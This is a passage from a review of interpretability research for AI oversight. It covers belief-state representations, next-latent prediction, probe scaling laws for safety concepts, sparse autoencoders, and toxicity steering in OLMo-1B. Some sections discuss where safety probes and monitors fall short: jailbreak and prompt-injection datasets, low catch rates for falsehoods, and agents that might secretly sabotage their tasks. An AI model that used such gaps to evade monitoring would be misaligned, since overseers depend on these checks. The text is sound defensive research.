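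Training on different data might avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu points out that many internal models predict equally well when the task is as narrow as this one. Training on chaotic motion as well as elliptical orbits would give force more predictive value, because forces work for both and ellipses are useless for chaotic motion. Liu also suggests restricting only some of a transformer's attention heads to recent positions, so that the others can still use the full context. Liu presents both ideas as directions for research, without results.

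### Enough of the board to find the legal moves

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the lily-pad task and in the board game Othello, where the model is given only the list of moves and the state is the arrangement of pieces. They trained five kinds of network on each. In the lily-pad task with five pads, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, and in Othello it was legal 99.2 to 99.9 per cent of the time.

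The inductive bias scores were much lower. One score measures whether a model treats sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and the other whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. On both, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game had still taught the model something useful about the board, because after further training to predict which colour had more pieces, it was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for a transformer that started from scratch.

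The models' mistakes suggest that they had learned which next moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such pairs and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. All five kinds of network showed this gap in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the networks to output the whole board, it often misplaced pieces but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

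This is roughly what we would expect if a model represented only what it needs to predict the next token. On the three inner pads of a row of five, all three calls are legal and equally likely, so a model can predict the next call without knowing which of these pads the frog is on. But to predict the whole sequence as well as possible, it has to recover the exact pad at some point, because the pad affects which later calls are legal. One jump left from the second pad takes the frog to the end of the row, where another jump left is illegal, but from the third pad it can jump left twice.

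### Belief states

When a hidden process generates the data, a *belief state* is the probability of each possible hidden state, given everything observed so far. This summary is sufficient for predicting the entire future.

For example, suppose a source endlessly repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. The hidden state is the current place in the cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows the random digit is next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being 0 in both cases, so the next-token probabilities are equal. But the belief states differ, because the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25 per cent chance of being 0 in the second.

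If the belief state is a list of probabilities $\eta$, then after a new token $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sources of this kind and compared their activations with the belief states from the formula. For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the final layer's activations reproduced the fractal, but failed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input. Another source emits two random digits and then a third that depends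 on whether they were equal. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. No single layer contained the whole geometry, but the activations of all layers together did. The transformer had kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token. Distances between the represented states closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95) and corresponded much less closely to differences in next-token probabilities (0.31).

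*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that next-token training does not guarantee that a model will form a belief state. Its example is a language with two equally common sequences, ACA and BCB. C always follows the first letter, so an optimal predictor can produce the same final activations after A as after B. Those activations aren't a belief state, because they don't determine the last letter. The model can still predict the last letter perfectly, because attention lets it look back at the first.

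Both results can hold because they concern different activations. Hu and colleagues' theorem is about the activations that go into the output layer. In their example, information about the first letter survives elsewhere in the network, where attention can reach it. Similarly, for the source with 36 belief states, Shai and colleagues found the geometry spread across layers and missing from the last one. The theorem also proves only that an optimal predictor can exist without a belief state in the activations it covers, whereas the experiments show what training produced in particular cases. Optimal prediction also doesn't guarantee that a belief state is linearly readable. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the same source perfectly without representing the geometry linearly.

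Larger models show similar geometry. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on long sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99, and steering the activations towards a different belief state shifted the predictions accordingly. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and they caution that the steering may have worked partly through next-token probabilities, which are a linear function of the belief state. They also needed to know the hidden process to fit the probes, and overseers do not know the process that generates ordinary text.

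### Training a model to predict its own next state

In November 2025, researchers proposed a way to push the belief state into the final activations, where it would be easier to find. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network $g$ that receives the transformer's final activations $h_t$ and the next token, and predicts the final activations one step later, $\hat h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$. The loss for one step is

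$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+1}],\hat h_{t+1})\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid \hat h_{t+1})\big)\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss. In the second, $\ell$ measures the distance between the real and predicted activations. The third compares the token probabilities that the two sets of activations produce. The small network can predict further ahead by running on its own output for $d$ steps, and the loss averages over those steps.

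The marker $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", keeps training from moving the real activations towards the prediction. Without such safeguards, a model could make its activations easy to predict by making them all the same. Hong shows that constant activations reduce the second term to zero, even though the model can then do no better than guess each token by its overall frequency. A low value of this term therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned more than those frequencies.

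Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the next token and its own next activations perfectly, its final activations are a belief state. The ACA and BCB example shows why. After the second letter, the model needs different activations for AC and BC in order to predict the last letter. The small network must predict these from the activations after the first letter and the token C. If the activations after A and B were the same, the small network would have identical inputs and couldn't produce two different predictions, so the model has to represent A and B differently from the first letter.

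Teoh and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and taxi routes through Manhattan. They also trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text.

| Measure | Steps ahead ($d$) | Next-token training | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid taxi routes between new pairs of places | 8 | 97.0% | 98.7% |
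| Valid taxi routes despite random detours | 8 | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Effective dimensions used by final activations, taxi task | 8 | 160 | 53 |
| Countdown puzzles solved | 1 | 33.1% | 54.8% |
| Language model perplexity (lower is better) | 1 | 10.52 | 10.83 |
| Language model average accuracy on benchmarks | 1 | 58.82% | 58.79% |

The gains were largest on tasks that require planning. On one such task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, next-latent prediction solved nearly every case, while the other methods failed on at least some of the graphs. Some of the benefit may come from training a model to predict further ahead. A method that predicts several future tokens did equally well with detours and, at eight steps, solved 57.3 per cent of the Countdown puzzles, compared with 58.7 per cent for next-latent prediction.

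For ordinary language modelling, the method barely improved accuracy and made predictions slightly worse, with a rise in perplexity equivalent to about 0.03 nats per token. With two steps instead of one, average accuracy rose to 59.21 per cent and perplexity to 10.88. The clearest practical gain was speed. The small network can draft several tokens for the main model to check, which made text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

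How much the method slows training depends on how many steps ahead it predicts. With one step, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained as fast as the standard one, at 3.09 updates per second. With eight, the rate fell to 1.73, a slowdown of 44 per cent. The small network adds about 6 per cent to the number of parameters during training, and developers can discard it afterwards.

### What this offers overseers

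Next-latent prediction could help with concepts whose effects appear only later in a text, such as a flaw in a program that explains an error message many lines further on. A belief state must keep information about such a flaw, and an overseer would know to look for it in the final activations. A little evidence for this comes from a collection of children's stories, on which linear probes predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better from the activations of models trained this way than from a standard model's. But Teoh and colleagues did not test probes for concepts such as deception or harm, or study how the new representations are structured.

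Their theorem also guarantees only that the information is present, not that a linear probe can read it. It gives no reason to expect a model to represent forces rather than ellipses when both predict equally well. The new terms are averages over all tokens, so they do little for rare concepts.

A summary of the past that is good for predicting the future can also leave out details an overseer cares about. In one test, Teoh and colleagues checked whether a model gives the same continuation for two taxis that reach the same junction by different routes and have the same destination. They count agreement as a success, and next-latent prediction raised the agreement rate from 65 to 71 per cent. An overseer who wanted to know whether a taxi had passed a particular building would need information about its route, which the model can drop at the junction. Earlier activations may still contain that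 information, but the final ones at the junction don't have to.

Some distinctions have little or no effect on the observations. In the simulated solar systems, a planet's own mass left almost no trace in its orbit, so training a model to predict orbits better would do almost nothing to make it encode that mass. Similarly, if a thief swaps the diamond in the vault for a replica that will always look identical on camera, a belief state for the video doesn't have to distinguish the two, however far ahead the model predicts. To make a model represent the difference, developers have to add data that depends on it, such as readings from another sensor or labels from people who have inspected the stone.

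## How frequency and model size affect what can be read from released models

Researchers can retrain toy networks and orbit models on different data, but retraining large language models takes too much compute, so they look for useful comparisons in models that developers have already released. Some facts appear in a model's training data thousands of times more often than others, and in some model families the largest model is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. Researchers can use these differences to estimate how frequency and size affect what an overseer can read from a model.

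### Facts whose parts often appear together

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares how often facts appear in the training data with how simply models retrieve them. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays" and "trumpet". The study used 25 relations, such as countries' capitals and people's mothers, with about 10,500 different subjects and objects.

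When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", its activations for the name at some middle layer, $s$, help determine the activations at the end of the last layer, $o$, which produce the next word. Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. A *linear relational embedding* replaces them all with one matrix and one constant vector:

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

To fit $W$, the researchers calculated how small changes in $s$ would change $o$ for eight examples of a relation, and averaged the results. The vector $b$ is the average difference between $o$ and $Ws$. They also multiplied $W$ by a constant for each relation, because the averaged matrix tends to underestimate how much $o$ changes. If the same $W$ and $b$ work for nearly every musician, the model represents "plays the instrument" linearly.

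To test this, they used the matrix in reverse to work out how to change the activations for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar". They then made the change while the model ran and checked its answer. The relation's *causality* score is the share of such edits that succeed. Another score, faithfulness, measures how often the linear map gives the same answer as the model. Merullo and colleagues relied on it less because a barely trained model that gives one answer to everything can score well.

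OLMo is an open family of models whose training data and data order are public, so the researchers could count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same sequence of text by each of eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. How often the two appear together therefore seems to matter more than how often either appears.

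In OLMo-7B, average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had co-occurred at least about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. If the thresholds hold more widely, training for longer on the same kind of data should lead models to represent rarer facts linearly too. A pair that appears once in every billion tokens would reach 2,000 occurrences after 2 trillion tokens, which is enough for OLMo-7B but only half of what OLMo-1B would need. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge.

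A model can also know facts well without representing them linearly. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when the prompt included five examples. Its causality score was only 44 per cent. An overseer who relied on the linear map would underestimate what the model could do. (A probe for one particular constellation might still work, since it doesn't need one map for the whole relation.)

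All this evidence is correlational, because the researchers could not afford to pretrain models on altered data. Relations with high counts, such as countries and their largest cities, may also be simpler in other ways. Nearly all the evidence is also about facts. For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation fell to 0.42, perhaps because co-occurrence is a worse measure of how often text expresses them. For example, a text can illustrate what a historian does without using the word "historian". Concepts like deception are even harder to count, since no pair of words identifies them.

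The relationship can also be used in reverse, to estimate how often something appeared in the training data, which might help an overseer who has only a model's weights. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo to estimate an object's frequency from its linear-map scores, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a predictor that used only the model's confidence and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana's estimated frequency was 4.6 times too low when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother, and 207 times too low when they asked about Prince Harry's.

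### Predicting how well a safety probe will work

Overseers want to read concepts such as falsehood and harm, for which there are no comparable counts. Model size is easier to study. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, October 2026) gives formulas that predict a probe's error from model size and the number of labelled examples.

Wu and Wei first needed harder tests, because a classifier that used only which words and short phrases occurred had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 publicly available safety datasets. A high probe score on those datasets need not mean that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. They made six datasets of minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the texts say that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or in the United States Marine Corps (false). In another, one text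 asks which printer produces passable "twenty pound notes" and the other asks which produces passable "stage money".

The truth dataset consists of such factual statements. In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes a true or false claim and the assistant agrees. The policy dataset pairs content with a rule that it does or does not break. The remaining three datasets contain harmful requests, each matched with a similar harmless one. One presents the requests plainly, another puts them inside jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply), and the last puts them inside documents or tool outputs that an AI agent might read, as in a prompt injection attack.

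The main experiments used 20 base models (models before post-training) from five families, with between 32 and a million labels for each. They used two probes: a simpler one that reads the last token at one layer, and an all-layer probe that reads every layer at every token. The two formulas below and the comparisons of families and tasks that follow them are for the all-layer probe.

The measure of error is $E = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}$, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. On truth judgement with Qwen2.5, a family of seven models, error with a million labels fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. A power law describes the decline:

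$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad A = 0.15,\quad \alpha = 0.22,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22} = 0.86$. Wu and Wei treat $E(N)$ as a floor that the probe approaches as the number of labels, $D$, grows:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad B = 3{,}400.$$

With no labels the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. With very many it approaches 0, which leaves only the floor.

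The 7B model in this family has about 7.6 billion parameters, so its error floor is $0.15 \times 7.6^{-0.22} \approx 0.096$. With 1,000 labels, the fraction is $3{,}400/(3{,}400 + 2{,}760) \approx 0.55$, and the predicted error is $0.096 + 0.404 \times 0.55 \approx 0.32$. With 100,000 labels, the fraction is about 0.012 and the predicted error is about 0.10, so another tenfold increase in labels would barely reduce it.

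These predictions are somewhat optimistic for this model. The formula gives an error of 0.20 at about 3,550 labels, but the probe needed about 6,200, and its error stayed slightly above 0.10 even with a million. The 3B model needed 3,100 labels to reach 0.20, so a larger model isn't always easier to read than the next smaller one.

Halving the floor requires a model $2^{1/0.22} \approx 23$ times larger. For the 72B model, that would mean about 1.7 trillion parameters, if the law held that far. Increasing size reduces the number of labels needed more than it reduces the floor. The 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, and the 72B model needed about 240.

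The formulas are accurate enough to help with planning. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next larger model's floor to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases across both kinds of probe. A straight line through the two largest of those smaller models did so in 54 per cent. The formulas also help in choosing a probe. For the 32B model, they predicted that the last-token probe would be better below 9,300 labels and the all-layer probe better above that. The measured crossover was at 9,100 labels.

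### Differences between families and tasks

In the other families, each doubling of size multiplied the error on truth judgement by 0.76 (Qwen3.5), 0.79 (Gemma-4), 0.89 (OLMo-3) or 0.93 (Ministral-3). At these rates, halving the error would take a Qwen3.5 model about 5.5 times larger but a Ministral-3 model nearly 800 times larger. The Ministral-3 figure is uncertain because it comes from three models, the largest less than four times the size of the smallest. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only three neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, $\alpha$ varied from 0.10 to 0.28. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 had steeper slopes than Qwen2.5 showed over similar size ranges, so at least some of the difference between families is probably real.

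The fitted law gives a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters a floor of about 0.055, roughly the same as Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Something other than size therefore had about the same effect as an eightfold increase in parameters. We can't tell from this comparison whether it was the data, the architecture or the length of training. Longer training did help in OLMo-3, the only family where the researchers tested checkpoints. The last-token probe's error on the 7B model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and to 0.111 in the released base model.

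Within Qwen2.5, the tasks also differed widely:

| Task | Error at 1B parameters | Multiplier per doubling | Labels for an error of 0.15, 7B | Labels for an error of 0.15, 72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 0.054 | 0.75 | 330 | 36 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.75 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.88 | 1,600 | 79 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.89 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.86 | 16,000 | 790 |
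| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.87 | 61,000 | 1,400 |

The jailbreak dataset reuses the requests from the first row, yet a probe on the 7B model needed almost 200 times as many labels to reach the same error. Some jailbreaks encode the request, for example by shifting every letter, so the model has to decode it before it can represent the harm. Monitors have to work on this kind of input, and their error on it also falls more slowly as models grow.

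Policy violation improved slowest. In Gemma-4, its error fell by only about 3 per cent per doubling. Its labels come from human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models, and they are probably noisier than the rest, so labelling mistakes may partly explain the slow progress.

### Whether scale closes the gap unaided

Larger models were easier to read in every combination of task and family, with both kinds of probe, which supports relying on scale. There is also no clear sign of a limit. Wu and Wei fitted formulas with a term for error that no amount of size or data could remove, and estimated that term to be zero on five of the six tasks. Post-training usually helped as well. On truth judgement, last-token probes on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of those on the base models.

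Such gains may still be too slow for a monitor. AUROC doesn't determine the false alarm rate, but if the probe's scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an error of 0.056, set to flag 1 per cent of true statements, would catch about 47 per cent of false ones. Halving the error, which takes a model 23 times larger, would raise that to about 65 per cent.

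Part of the error on truth judgement probably comes from missing knowledge, since a model can't represent a claim about Bruce Darnell's military service as false if it never learned where he served. The sycophancy results fit this explanation, because that dataset uses only facts that a 0.5B model already judged correctly, and the error on it falls much faster with size. Larger models also have wider activations, which give a linear probe more numbers to work with and, as in the toy networks, leave more room for each concept. Width predicted the error about as well as the number of parameters did, so these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

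The datasets also don't test the hardest distinctions. In the truth dataset, each false answer is true of somebody else, and a well-informed person would reject it. A probe that detected "what people would say" would therefore score as well as one that detected "what is true". Scale might make both easier to detect without showing an overseer which one the probe had found. Using the laws also requires labelled examples, and it may be hard to collect even a few hundred realistic examples of something like an agent secretly sabotaging its own task.

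Finally, a model may not use a concept that a probe can read from it. In the sycophancy dataset the assistant's agreement is scripted, so a successful probe shows that the activations distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one, but not that the model would use this distinction when choosing its own reply. The causality score used by Merullo and colleagues comes closer to testing use, because it requires that changing the activations changes the answer. Wu and Wei's experiments measure only how well probes read concepts from the activations.

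### Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need for labels, but the way they learn gives them a bias of their own against rare concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from it:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

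Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is how strongly that direction is active. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so that few directions are active at once.

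Training averages this loss over many tokens, so frequency matters here as it does for predictive value. A direction that improves the reconstruction on one token in ten million lowers the average loss 1/10,000 as much as one that gives the same improvement on one token in a thousand. Even if the language model has learned a rare concept, giving it a direction in the autoencoder does little to reduce the loss. Rare directions also form slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that when a feature does not interact with others, the average update to its direction is proportional to how often it is active. The paper proposes a training rule that divides out this frequency.

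A larger dictionary has more room for rare concepts but can still miss them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites earlier work at Anthropic in which even very large autoencoders found directions for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. That work suggested that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a billion directions.

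Image models allow a more direct comparison with what people recognize. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes of birds or 80 kinds of object. For each label, they searched for up to three autoencoder directions that together were active only on the photographs with that label. All four types of autoencoder scored well below linear probes on the same activations. Much of the information was therefore linearly readable, but the autoencoders had not isolated it.

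One failure involved birds with purple underparts, which are rare in the collection. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched directions showed such a bird. Klotz and colleagues attribute the failure to too few examples, but this is only one case.

They also edited photographs to change one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched directions responded. For one common type of autoencoder trained on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 directions, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A direction can match a label by responding to something that usually appears alongside the labelled feature. For example, one that matched "sports ball" seemed to respond to tennis scenes in general. Medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance overall.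 These autoencoders were trained on small image collections, where large dictionaries may overfit, so the best size for a language model could be quite different.

Muhamed and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training data instead of its size. An overseer supplies a small set of texts about a subject. A search tool finds similar texts in a large corpus, and a general autoencoder then trains further on the activations they produce. Concepts that are rare in the whole corpus become common in this selection. Starting from 9,200 tokens of physics papers, the researchers retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text. The resulting autoencoder had directions for more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text. A test on toxic text gave similar results.

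They also tried a loss that gives more weight to the examples with the worst reconstructions:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{tL_i}\right).$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and the tenth, which contains a rare concept, has a loss of 5. The tenth example has 10 per cent of the weight in the next update under the ordinary average, and 86 per cent with $t = 1$. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a very large $t$ reduced the worst errors on rare words but slightly raised the average error. The directions also became broader, which makes rare concepts easier to detect but precise edits harder.

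In the main practical test, a small classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers used autoencoders to find and remove the directions that carried gender information. Accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst rose from 24.4 per cent to 76.0 per cent with general autoencoders and to 88.5 per cent with specialized ones, which had needed only five biographies as a starting point. When the researchers retrained the classifier after the removal, the two kinds of autoencoder gave nearly equal results, 89.0 per cent for the general ones and 89.5 per cent for the specialized ones.

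This is weaker evidence about rare concepts than it may appear, because gender is a common one. The researchers also used labelled data in which gender and profession were independent to choose which directions to remove, and an overseer may not have such data. The specialized method needs starting examples that represent the concept well, or its search will retrieve the wrong texts. An overseer with good examples could use them to train a probe directly, so the specialized autoencoder is most useful for finding related concepts that nobody has labelled.

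## Adding toxic text to the pretraining of OLMo-1B

Developers often filter insults, threats and obscenity out of pretraining data to make their models less likely to produce them. But filtering also makes toxicity rarer in the data, so representing it helps a model less in predicting the text. A model trained on filtered text might therefore be worse at recognizing toxicity.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found this trade-off in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers scored web pages with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, and trained models on what remained after removing pages above various thresholds. The strictest threshold removed 39 per cent of the data. Models trained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity, even after the researchers fine-tuned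 every model on labelled examples of that task. Having less training data doesn't explain this result, because removing the 8 per cent of the data with the lowest toxicity scores produced the models that identified toxicity best on every dataset.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added toxic text to OLMo-1B's pretraining data instead of removing it, then tested whether this made the model's toxicity easier to suppress. Earlier research had found that alignment training tends to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text rather than remove them. If these mechanisms remain anyway, a model that represents toxicity more clearly might be easier to control.

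### Entanglement in a small transformer

Li and colleagues began with invented data and a network that had more features than dimensions. They defined the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions also count as entangled.

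For example, if three features lie along lines in a plane that are 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20 degrees apart and the third is as far as possible from both, the third feature has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. Entanglement also measures a side effect of steering. Moving the activations one unit along $v_i$ changes the reading along $v_j$ by $v_i\cdot v_j$, so a feature's entanglement is the size of the largest change that steering it by one unit causes in the reading of any other feature.

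The data came from three cyclic Markov chains, random processes that move through the same four states with different transition probabilities. Each chain produces four distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues counted each sequence as a feature. The transformer therefore had to fit 12 features into activations with only four dimensions. For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

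$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more, which here is 0.43.

Li and colleagues varied how much data one of the chains contributed and trained the transformer ten times on each dataset. When the chain was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward the average for the other features, about 0.8, which still meant heavy overlap. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect of rarity in their toy networks.

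### Six mixtures of web pages and 4chan posts

Unlike Merullo and colleagues, Li and colleagues could change the pretraining data, though only at a small scale. They trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on six mixtures of clean text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions on what people write. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture.

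To test whether the added text made toxicity easier to detect from the model's activations, they used 8,960 short texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection about minority groups that people had rated for toxicity. They fitted a linear probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The probes were on average more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean model, but only by about one percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The interval seems to reflect variation between the heads of one pair of models, so it doesn't show how much the difference would vary between training runs.

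For steering, the average probe accuracy across heads matters less than the accuracy of the best heads. Li and colleagues steered only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, 8 per cent of the total. Changing a head that barely encodes toxicity would do little to reduce it and could disrupt other things the head does. The model trained with 4chan text had more heads at the high end of the accuracy range, so there were better places to intervene.

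Two other checks supported the same conclusion. When the researchers asked the models directly whether ToxiGen texts were toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, they counted about 6 as toxic for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan text, though counts from such short lists depend a lot on judgement.

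These tests show that toxicity became somewhat easier to read. None of them measures whether it also became less entangled with other features, as the toy experiment would predict, because that would require knowing the directions of those features in the language model.

### What steering achieved at 10 per cent

The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of the chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. Li and colleagues tried three strengths, and also tried instructing the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to elicit toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. To measure any decline in capability, they used the language-modelling loss on ordinary web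 text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
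| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any treatment, the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. With weak steering, the 4chan model's toxicity score on ToxiGen fell from 49.5 to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only from 41.4 to 36.3. The two models had almost the same loss, 2.65 and 2.63 respectively. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token fell by about 46 per cent. Weak steering reduced that probability by about 3 per cent.

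The same steering strength can affect two models differently, so comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the model trained with 4chan text still did much better. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering (16.3 against 19.8), and its loss was much lower. On Real Toxicity Prompts, its advantage was smaller and disappeared at higher strengths. The 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, while the clean model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88 with strong steering.

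Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 nats in the 4chan model and 0.28 in the clean one, and medium steering also raised it about twice as much in the 4chan model. This is a problem for the entanglement explanation, because steering should disrupt other concepts less if toxicity is better separated from them in that model. But the 4chan model's activations may have moved further at the same setting, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about entanglement. Measuring the size of each shift and its effect on unrelated concepts would help settle the question.

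The result for instructions doesn't depend on probes. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the instruction left the clean model's toxicity score almost unchanged, at 31.0, but lowered the 4chan model's from 46.1 to 24.8 without raising its loss. This suggests that the 4chan model could itself use what it had learned about toxicity to follow the instruction.

At every steering strength, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10 per cent and then began to rise, although it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues did not establish why. One possibility is that the representation of toxicity improves less with each addition, as in the toy experiment, while the model's tendency to write toxic text keeps growing. They expect the best share to depend on the model and the data, and recommend that developers find it by experiment.

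### Preference training and supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually control models through further training rather than steering, so Li and colleagues applied two common training methods to the models trained on up to 20 per cent 4chan text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

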